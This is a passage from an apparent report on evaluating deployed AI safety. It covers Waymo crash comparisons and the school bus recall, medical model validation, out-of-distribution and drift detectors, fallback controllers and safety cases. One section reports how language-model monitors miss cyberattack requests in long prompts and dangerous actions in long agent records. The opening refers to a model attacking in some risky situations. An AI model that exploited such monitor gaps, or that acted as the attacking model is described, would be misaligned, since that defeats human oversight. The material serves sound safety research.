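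A developer needs both kinds of figure, because the 12% doesn't measure how often such a situation would arise and the 0.063% is almost no evidence of what Astra would do in one. If the situation arose in one of a million tasks and the model attacked in 12% of those, the overall rate would be about 1 in 8 million, far too low for random replay to detect. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, much like the importance sampling described earlier. That would detect rarer failures, but not those in situations absent from past conversations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for very long tasks that behaved in ways its pre-release tests had missed. The company discovered this only through limited internal use, and paused access.

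## Safety records of robotaxis and medical AI in use

Robotaxis have a longer public safety record than any recent language model. By Waymo's own count, its cars had driven 170.7 million miles with no human driver by December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) uses these totals to study how insurers should price the risk.

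Robotaxi safety records avoid the main weakness of tests because the weather, traffic and pedestrians are real. But calculating a failure rate from them requires counts of failures and miles driven, and interpreting that rate requires a baseline for comparison.

### Comparing crashes with human drivers

Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at Waymo, compared 56.7 million of the company's driverless miles with human driving in the same areas. The driverless cars were in crashes that injured pedestrians 92% less often, and in crashes that injured cyclists 82% less often. The largest reduction, 96%, was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

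In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), though they too had to rely on Waymo's mileage. For the human benchmark, they divided police-reported crashes from the same urban areas and years by federal estimates of miles driven. They left out freeways, where Waymo's cars did not yet drive without a human driver. The benchmark was 4.06 crash involvements per million miles, based on about 900,000 involvements in 222 billion miles.

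The Waymo data were harder to work with because, until 2025, companies had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, even a scraped undercarriage, while people don't report about half of all crashes to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the car.

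Judging which crashes are reportable is a test oracle, and the result depends heavily on it. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo reports gives about 7.4 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate. Teoh and colleagues judged that 64 of them were reportable or might be, which gives 1.28 per million, 68% below the human rate. The difference would disappear if they had wrongly excluded about 140 other reports, which seems unlikely.

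The results varied by city:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The human total weights each city by how much people drive there. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city instead lowers the benchmark to about 3.8, and the reduction is still 67%, so the mix of cities doesn't explain the result. But we can infer almost nothing about Austin from the average. Waymo's two crashes there in about 560,000 miles are compatible with anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

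The results vary just as much by crash type. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but their estimated rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher. The cyclist estimate is based on three crashes, and its 95% interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. It doesn't support a claim that the cars are safer around cyclists, but it doesn't contradict Kusano and colleagues either, since they counted injuries.

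Empty cars also distort the injury figures. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had no one inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in crash severity between automated and human-driven cars.

That paper covers every operator that files federal reports, because it compares the types of crash that occur instead of crash rates. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. An operator could have a favourable mix of crash types and still crash often, so these figures complement the mileage studies but can't replace them.

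Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify the written reports, which come from the operators. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Its classifications apparently reflected the operators' framing, despite instructions to use only the contact points. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points to analyse who hit whom.

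### Why deaths need so many more miles

In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. They had a nonfatal injury crash about every 670,000 miles. The rule of thumb for clean tests, an upper bound of 3/*n*, shows what this difference means for the evidence:

| | Injury crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
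| Expected from human drivers in 50 million miles | 74 | 1.1 |
| Waymo's count in 50 million miles | 14 | 0 |
| Miles with none needed to show a rate below the human one | 2 million | 136 million |

Another seven Waymo crashes had injuries of unknown severity, none of them fatal. Even if all seven count as injury crashes, the total is far below 74. The absence of deaths is much weaker evidence, because human drivers would also drive 50 million such miles without a fatal crash about a third of the time.

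*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reported that its 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor crashes, which are far more common than severe ones. Human drivers would be expected to have about 4.4 fatal crashes over 200 million miles on similar streets. Zero fatal crashes over that distance would be good evidence that robotaxis have a lower rate, but one would be borderline, because human drivers would have one or none about 7% of the time.

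This arithmetic treats the car as the same system throughout, but each software release can change the risk, and a rate averaged over several years mixes many releases. In 2025 Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so a release that lasted eight weeks would accumulate 16 million miles. At the human rate, 0.4 fatal crashes would be expected over that distance, so the next release would arrive before anyone could measure the current one's fatality rate.

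New cities have the same problem. In Jang's insurance model, a city's own crash record got only 12% to 46% of the weight in estimating its risk, and the average over all cities got the rest. More than 90% of the 116 million miles in that analysis came from three metropolitan areas. New kinds of road add to the difficulty. In 2026 Waymo recalled software that could drive its cars into closed freeway construction zones at speed, according to NHTSA. The IIHS comparison had left out freeways.

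### The school bus recall

The failure behind the vehicle claim began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo had earlier programmed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. The new release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, this meant the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus and make the car drive on. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

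On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus and then drove around the front of it, passing close to children getting off and then the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). It judged that similar incidents had probably already occurred, given how many miles Waymo's cars were driving.

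More reports came from Austin, where the school district eventually documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). According to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*, the district said five incidents happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may have had the old software. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo declined.

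Waymo filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, after every car had received the update. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. When it announced the decision, Waymo said the updates had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, 2025). It also said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025).

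Waymo's school bus violations are consistent with its good average crash rate, because a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to that rate. Waymo's cars could have repeated the violation for months without affecting any of the comparisons above.

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the update, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reports that the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so a comparison with human drivers could favour Waymo even while the claim about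 its vehicle was false.

By mid-January the Austin district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate, which does not mean it has found that the remedy failed. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, but kept the total confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

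### Checking the repair

The vehicle claim in temporal logic was

G((*r* ∧ *s*) → (*s* W ¬*r*))

so a car that has stopped for flashing lights must stay stopped until they go off. The Atlanta car broke this rule, and so did the Austin car in January. But the first event in Waymo's own chronology is a car that slowed to 5 mph and then carried on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. That car never stopped, so the formula counts it as compliant, and a monitor built on the formula would have missed the earliest known case. The formula that forbids passing would have caught it, if the car had room to stop.

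The two Austin-style failures look identical in a recording but have different causes. Waymo's repair stopped the software from giving priority to getting out of the bus's way. In January the car waited, then acted on a wrong answer from a remote assistant, who had told the car that there were no active signals. The repair may have worked as designed in that encounter. A proof about the braking program, like the one described earlier, could also have held throughout, because the car had been given false information about the signals.

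A developer can check that a repair fixes the cause it found, or that the repaired system satisfies the original safety property. The first is easier, since engineers can replay the recorded encounters and confirm that the cars now wait, but it does not rule out other ways of breaking the property. Waymo reported that validation of the update had succeeded, but did not describe the tests in its recall report.

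NHTSA's "majority" also doesn't show how well the repair worked. The update ended about nine weeks after the faulty software's wide release, and most of a school year followed. Even if incidents per week had fallen by two-thirds, more than half could still have happened after the update, and Waymo was also driving more miles. The repair could have helped a great deal without making the vehicle claim true.

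Austin had been averaging 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, two weeks without a violation would occur by chance only 5% of the time, so they would be reasonable evidence of some improvement. Evidence of a tenfold improvement would take 20 school weeks without a violation, assuming that the cars meet as many buses as before and someone records every violation.

That second assumption is doubtful. The bus in the January incident had cameras that film passing cars, and a district without them would record far fewer violations. Citations capture even fewer, because someone has to notice a violation and decide to issue a citation. Waymo's reply covers only citations, so it doesn't establish that the company's cars have stopped passing school buses.

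### Medical models across hospitals and over time

A medical model's missed diagnoses are harder to notice than a robotaxi's driving errors. The standard example is a model that the records company Epic supplied to hundreds of US hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

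At the alert threshold studied, the sepsis model raised an alarm in 18% of stays, and 12% of those alarms were correct. It missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Lyons and colleagues (2023) evaluated the model at nine hospitals in one network and found AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.73, so a single figure for the network would have misrepresented the model's performance at some hospitals.

The model's measured accuracy also depends on when in a patient's stay the predictions are made. In a later Michigan study, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when it could use predictions from the whole stay. That fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's accuracy came too late to help, probably because it was picking up signs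 that doctors already suspected an infection.

Newer evidence from breast screening is more encouraging. Eisemann and colleagues (2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites, where radiologists could choose to read scans with AI support. With AI support, the radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women for further tests. Because the radiologists chose when to use the AI, the two groups of scans may have differed, so the researchers adjusted for this statistically.

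Cancers that radiologists miss come to light only when women fall ill between screenings, so a higher detection rate doesn't show how many were missed. In 2026, after two years of follow-up, the randomised Swedish MASAI trial reported 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a difference small enough to be chance. Random assignment makes this comparison more convincing than the German one, but a hospital that installs a new version of the software can't wait two years to learn whether it misses more cancers.

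Doctors' performance can change too, even if the model stays the same. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopy. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. A hospital that tracked only AI-assisted examinations would have missed this drop. The doctors may have come to rely on the software, although other changes over those months could also explain the drop.

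*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counted 182 recalls, affecting 60 of 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls are a rough measure of safety, because a device with none may be safe or may make errors that its users haven't recognised. A doctor who trusts a false reassurance from a sepsis model has no reason to report it until the patient's condition reveals the mistake, and by then the delay has done harm.

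## Checks made while the system is running

Crash records and follow-up studies reveal a failure only after it has happened, but a check that runs alongside the system can act sooner. Such a check also lets developers rely on a proof or test result that covers only the operational design domain (ODD), provided the system detects when it has left that domain and then does something safe.

A runtime check has three parts. Detection means recognising that the conditions have changed, decision means choosing the right response in time, and fallback means carrying out a response that is safe in the new conditions. Any of the three can fail while the other two work.

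### A car that detected the flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the car detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away but nobody was hurt.

In this case the system detected the water but responded wrongly. It slowed down, which is sensible for a puddle but does not make deep water passable. A more sensitive flood detector would not have helped, though one that could judge depth might have. In the recall over closed freeway construction zones, by contrast, the software reportedly could not recognise the closures (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026).

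On the day of the flood, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This interim remedy means fewer cars have to make the decision, but it doesn't improve the decision. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

### What a missed departure costs

Suppose a car has an accident on at most 1 in 100,000 trips because of failures inside its ODD. On 1 trip in 1,000 it leaves the ODD in a way that will cause an accident unless it responds, and its detector misses 5% of these departures. If the decision and the fallback always work,

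accident rate ≤ 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00006

or 6 in 100,000 trips. Missed departures account for five of the six, so a better proof about behaviour inside the ODD would barely change the total. If the fallback also fails in 2% of the departures that the car detects, the bound rises to about 8 in 100,000.

The bound depends on how often the car leaves its ODD. If a wet winter raises that rate from 1 trip in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the bound becomes about 1 trip in 1,000. If the rate is unknown, every trip might include an unsafe departure, so the bound is about 5% of trips.

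The 5% miss rate also needs evidence. Detecting all 59 of 59 test departures would support it with 95% confidence, but only for that mix of departures. For example, a detector might catch every departure caused by fog and none caused by floods. In a place where floods cause 5% of departures and fog causes the rest, it would miss 5% of departures overall, but it would miss all of them during a flood.

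Checking repeatedly helps less than it would if the detector's errors were independent. Ten images of the same flood look much alike, so a detector that misses one will probably miss the rest. If its errors were independent, a detector that misses 5% of individual images would miss all ten about once in 10 trillion attempts.

### Rules on measurable conditions

The simplest detector compares measurements with the limits in the ODD. For example, a system might end service when rainfall exceeds a set level. Waymo's interim remedy is a check of this kind. Such rules are ordinary software, so engineers can verify them easily.

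The rules are crude, however. A flood warning for a whole district keeps cars off dry roads. The rules also miss what EASA calls novelties, such as standing water on a dry day when the ODD lists only rainfall.

### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to catch conditions that nobody listed. They score how familiar each input is and flag any that score below a threshold. The classic score is the network's confidence in its top label. Other detectors measure how far the network's internal activity on the input is from its activity on training images.

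A detector's performance depends heavily on how unfamiliar the input is. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that a detector that treats ImageNet photographs as familiar had an AUROC of 0.967 on pictures of textures, but 0.842 on NINCO, a set of objects that are harder to tell from the familiar ones.

Another common measure, FPR95, makes the detector look worse. Testers set the threshold so that the detector is right about 95% of one kind of image, familiar or unfamiliar, and report how often it is wrong about the other kind. The figure was 18% for textures and 61% for NINCO. Researchers differ on which kind they hold at 95%, so 61% means either that the detector misses most unfamiliar images or that it has to flag most familiar ones to keep its misses down to 5%. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports an average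 of 51% for the confidence score alone, even on images that are clearly unlike ImageNet.

No detector is best for every network. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same design and training images but different training methods. The pairing of detector and network explained 21% of the variation in results, far more than either did alone. A developer who retrains a network therefore has to test its detector again.

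Krumpl and colleagues also found that the confidence score is worse at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones when the network has misclassified the familiar ones. Its AUROC was 0.91 for correctly classified familiar images and 0.68 for misclassified ones. GRAM, a detector based on statistics of the network's internal activity, scored 0.90 in both cases but could not tell correct classifications from wrong ones at all. The confidence score's weakness can be useful in a safety check, since a car should also be careful when it has misread an ordinary scene.

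The unfamiliar images in these benchmarks show new categories of object, so the figures don't measure how often a detector would flag a familiar object in unusual conditions, such as a school bus in heavy snow.

### Why no detector works for everything

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether a detector trained only on familiar examples can learn to recognise unfamiliar ones. They call this task learnable if, as the training data grows, the detector's error approaches the lowest error any available detector could achieve, whatever the familiar and unfamiliar distributions are. They proved that the task is not learnable when there are no restrictions on those distributions.

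One reason is that the two distributions can overlap. If the same image could come from either, the best verdict depends on how common unfamiliar images are, which can't be estimated from the training data because it contains none of them.

Even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, a detector may be unable to learn to tell them apart. Suppose a detector measures only brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its training images are at 0.30, 0.34 and 0.38. An image at 0.32 might be familiar, because everything from 0.3 to 0.4 is, or that brightness might occur only when the camera is faulty. The training data fits both possibilities, and more data would narrow the gaps between values without closing them. Fang and colleagues proved a result of this kind for detectors of limited complexity. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri,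 2025) extended it to detectors of any complexity.

A further assumption can make the task learnable. For example, if unfamiliar images always differ from every familiar one by more than 0.05 in brightness, anything within 0.05 of a training image must be familiar. With enough training images, almost all familiar images fall within that distance of one, and the detector can flag anything farther away. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that a minimum distance like this is sufficient. It is also sufficient to assume that familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap and that either has a smooth distribution.

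The theorems show that developers have to assume something about how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones, but they don't rule out a good flood detector. The assumption may be wrong, because a flooded road at dusk, for example, can look very much like a wet one.

### Alarms for drift

A drift alarm looks for a change in a whole stream of inputs instead of judging each one. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, describe one that works like a series of fair bets:

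1. Before use, collect *n* scores, such as the network's uncertainty about *n* ordinary images. In order, they divide the scale into *n* + 1 slots.
2. Start with a stake of 1. Before each new score arrives, spread the stake over the slots.
3. Calculate the chance of each slot if nothing has changed. For new score number *t*, it is (1 + the number of earlier new scores in that slot)/(*n* + *t*).
4. Multiply the stake by the share placed on the slot where the score landed, divided by the chance of that slot.
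5. Raise the alarm if the stake reaches 1/*α*.

Three calibration scores create four slots, and the first new score has a 1/4 chance of landing in each. A program that puts half its stake on the highest slot doubles the stake if the score lands there. The chance that the next score lands in that slot then rises to 2/5, because the calibration scores may have been low by luck. The same bet would therefore multiply the stake by only 1.25 if it won again.

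If nothing has changed, the expected stake stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*. An alarm set to go off at a stake of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, however long the monitoring lasts. This assumes that the scores are independent, but successive video frames are not independent.

Many alarms add each new score to the reference set. After a change, the set fills with changed scores, so later ones start to look normal. Kuang and Xia keep the set fixed. With 20 clean photographs for reference and a stream of heavily corrupted ones, their alarm reached an 80% chance of detecting the change after 28 images, compared with 176 for a standard alarm with a growing set.

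A small fixed reference set limits how reliably an alarm can detect a change, because even an endless stream of new data adds no information about the old distribution. Kuang and Xia derived this limit for scores that follow a bell curve whose average shifts. With 20 reference scores and a shift of half a standard deviation, no alarm with this kind of guarantee can have more than a 72% chance of ever going off. With 100 reference scores, the limit is above 99.9%.

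An alarm can also correctly detect a change that doesn't make the model's predictions worse. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, give the example of a sepsis model whose patients become younger. This makes prediction easier, but a standard alarm may still go off. Their method first tries to correct for the new mix of patients by reweighting, and raises an alarm if that fails. It requires data on which patients actually had sepsis, which may arrive late.

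Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a simpler alarm on four classifiers that screen text for language models. The alarm detected 86.8% of changes, after about 40 inputs on average. The changes were large, mostly from harmless prompts to harmful ones. On mixed traffic like a real service's, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated the threshold on representative traffic.

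An alarm that needs dozens of inputs before it goes off can't stop the first car that reaches a flooded road. It is better suited to slower responses, such as the retraining, data collection and human review that *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) lists.

### A simple controller that takes over

When a car has to respond within a second, engineers can prepare the fallback in advance. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine, a simple verified controller stands by, and a switch chooses between them. The complex controller can be a learned one. The whole system is safe if engineers can define a set of *recoverable* states that meets these conditions:

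- Every recoverable state is safe, and the machine starts in one.
- From any recoverable state, the simple controller keeps the machine in recoverable states.
- The switch lets the learned controller act only if every state that could result before the next check is recoverable.

The machine then stays within the recoverable set, whatever the learned controller does. As with the verified agent framework, this requires no proof about the learned part.

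Suppose a car is approaching a stopped bus, and the simple controller brakes at 4 m/s². At speed *v* it needs *v*²/8 metres to stop, so a state is recoverable if the gap is at least that long. The switch checks every tenth of a second, and the learned controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At 15 metres per second, one more step of full acceleration would move the car 1.5 metres closer to the bus and leave it needing 28.9 metres to stop. The switch must give control to the simple controller if the gap is less than 30.4 metres, because after another step the car might be unable to stop in time.

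A *shield* applies the same test to individual actions. It might reject the acceleration but let the learned controller keep driving if the controller brakes hard enough instead.

These guarantees hold only within their own ODD. On an icy road where the brakes can slow the car at only 2 m/s², the car needs 56 metres to stop, and the switch would act far too late. The guarantees also depend on the car's perception, as does the braking proof described earlier.

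In San Antonio, a shield that forbade entering water that might be impassable could have kept the car out, because the car had already detected the water. But a car that stops in the road for every large puddle may be hit from behind, so the rule would also need a good depth estimate or a safe place to stop.

Other systems have no obvious safe fallback. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and an AI agent that halts halfway through reorganising a database may leave it unusable. A hospital can hand a case back to a doctor, but the Polish colonoscopy study suggests that doctors may become less skilled while they rely on the software.

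### Monitors for language models

A chatbot has an easier fallback because it can refuse or stop writing. The main difficulty is detecting when it should. Developers can have another language model classify each request, or run a probe on the answering model's internal activity. Probes need far less additional computation because the model produces that activity anyway.

Studies from 2025 had found both kinds of monitor promising, according to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained all but one of the probes below only on short prompts, then also tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens:

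| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| New probe selected by the researchers | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as classifier | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

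These monitors would have looked similar in a test on short prompts. The linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt, which weakens the signal as prompts get longer. The selected probe takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, but this also gives harmless text more chances to score highly. Another probe that relied on maximums flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts solved most of the problem but cost 22 times as much.

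The selected probe handled long inputs but still missed 26% of attacks in conversations with several turns. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave fewer errors overall than using either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has used these findings in probes that now run in Gemini.

Length is also a problem for monitors that read the records of AI agents. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger report that coding agents' records often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier benchmarks rarely went beyond 100,000. They found that leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, missed dangerous actions more often in longer records. *Paranoid Monitors* reports a different failure on a simulated bank-transfer task. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless records higher suspicion scores on average than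 malicious ones, which changing the alarm threshold can't fix.

The monitor can also crash or respond too late, so developers must decide in advance what happens then. *Undercurrent* (2026), a system for running probes in live services, supports probes that "fail open", which let the answer continue unchecked, and probes that "fail closed", which block it. Failing open adds to the miss rate. For example, a probe that misses 5% of violations and times out on 2% of requests lets about 7% of violations through. Failing closed avoids this, but every timeout then interrupts a user who has probably done nothing wrong.

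## Combining the evidence in a safety case

A developer who has a proof, some test results and a monitor must still explain why these together make the system safe enough to use. A safety case sets out that explanation as a structured argument about one system in one setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal use of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers and healthcare organisations, among others, have since adopted them.

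### Claims, arguments and reasons for doubt

One common format for a safety case has claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim as a true-or-false statement and the argument as the link between the evidence and the claim. Suppose a car behaves correctly in 300 staged encounters with a school bus, and its developer claims that the car violates the rule in at most 1 of 100 encounters on public roads. In the argument, the developer has to explain why staged encounters resemble real ones.

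A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a video of the car passing a bus.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a faulty camera at the test track.
- An undercutting defeater is a gap between good evidence and the claim. For example, all 300 encounters may have taken place in daylight.

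Under the *Assurance 2.0* method (2020), developers search systematically for defeaters and record each one with their response. They can refute the daylight objection by testing at night, avoid it by limiting the claim to daylight, or accept it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that until they deal with the objection, the claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported.

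Some practitioners report confidence as the number of defeaters resolved out of the total, according to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). A car's safety case could score 9 out of 10 and still have a serious defeater unresolved, such as that nobody tested the car in the dark.

### The York method for machine learning

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), in which engineers build the safety case while they build the learned component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate its six stages with a network that finds stop signs in video:

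1. **Scoping.** Engineers describe the component and its surroundings, and work out which safety requirements apply to it. The network must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, report a false one in fewer than 1% of frames, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these into measures that suit machine learning. Here the network needs an average precision of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign.
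3. **Data.** They specify what the data must contain and collect separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification. The example's images come from Germany, so the engineers remove signs that British roads don't have. They also add synthetic images because heavy rain is too rare.
4. **Learning.** Developers train many candidate networks, record the reasons for each design choice, and select one that passes the internal tests.
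5. **Verification.** Testers who work independently of the developers try the network on new and deliberately difficult images. Where they can, they also prove properties, such as how much fog it tolerates.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers log their assumptions about the hardware, software and environment, repeat the tests on the car's own computer, and monitor whether the assumptions still hold.

At each stage, the engineers fill in a standard argument template, and they combine the completed arguments into one safety case. If something fails at one stage, they may have to return to an earlier one.

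The translation in the second stage can easily lose part of the original requirement. Average precision is the area under a curve that plots precision against the share of signs found. A network that finds 90% of signs without false alarms and never finds the rest scores 0.90, yet it breaks the 95% requirement. Paterson and colleagues tell engineers to justify the threshold against the original requirements, which should rule out a threshold of 0.90. The data stage is also demanding, because the listed conditions have 1,728 combinations and the example requires images of every one that can occur.

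Other teams have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment, emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts. It is meant for components such as image classifiers, not language models, which developers don't train for one narrow task on a matching dataset. The form of the argument is still useful for language models.

### A small case for the assistant claim

Suppose a developer claims that, over the next three months of consumer chat, users will receive a misstatement about tools in at most 1 of 10,000 responses. The product includes a monitor that compares each response with the tool log and blocks mismatches. The developer divides the claim into two:

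- The model misstates its tools in at most 1 of 2,000 responses.
- The monitor blocks at least 80% of those misstatements.

If both hold, the rate that reaches users is at most

1/2,000 × 0.2 = 1/10,000

Here is the evidence, with the main assumption behind each item:

| Evidence | What it supports | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No misstatements in 6,000 random responses from a trial release | The model's rate is at most 1 in 2,000 | Trial users' conversations resemble everyone's |
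| A forecast of 4 per 100,000 from replayed conversations | The same | Simulated tools behave like real ones |
| The monitor caught 14 of 14 misstatements from earlier releases | The monitor blocks at least 80% | New misstatements resemble old ones |

The trial and the monitor test each give 95% confidence. The two combined also give 95% confidence, because if the overall claim is false, at least one of its two parts is false, and a false part has at most a 5% chance of passing its test. Without the monitor, the developer would need 30,000 clean responses.

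The forecast is well below the model's limit of 50 per 100,000. If it were wrong by a factor of 1.5, the median error in OpenAI's forecasts, the rate would still be below the limit. An error as large as the one for calculator hacking, a factor of 21, would put the rate at 84 per 100,000. The forecast is therefore useful evidence for the claim, especially if the trial had few users, but it isn't sufficient on its own.

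Suppose a reviewer suspects that the grader misses misstatements in responses with long chains of tool calls. People read 100 such responses that the grader had passed and find two misstatements. If long chains make up 5% of responses, these missed cases alone suggest a rate of about 1 in 1,000 across all responses, twice the model's limit. The defeater remains unresolved, so the claim is unsupported until the developer either improves the grader and repeats the trial or restricts the product to shorter tasks.

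### Evidence that fails together

The trial and the forecast look like two separate reasons to trust the model, but both depend on the grader. Suppose each has a 5% chance of looking good when the claim is false. If those chances were independent, both would mislead the developer only 0.25% of the time. But suppose there is a 4% chance that the grader can't recognise the misstatements, in which case every result that relies on it looks good. The chance that *n* such results all mislead is

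*s* + (1 − *s*)*u*ⁿ

where *s* is 0.04 and *u*, the chance that a result misleads for its own separate reasons, is about 0.01. For two results this is slightly over 4%, sixteen times the figure for independent evidence. However many results the developer adds, it never falls below 4%.

If the monitor uses the same language model as the grader, both could miss a paraphrase that leaves out a tool's warning. The trial would then fail to reveal that the monitor lets such misstatements through. Having people grade the trial would remove much of this dependence between monitor and grader. Switching to another company's model might help less, because the two models may make the same mistakes.

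A shared test distribution causes the same problem. If the trial and the replayed conversations both predate a feature for attaching files, neither can reveal mistakes in handling attached files, however large the samples are.

### A published case for a frontier model

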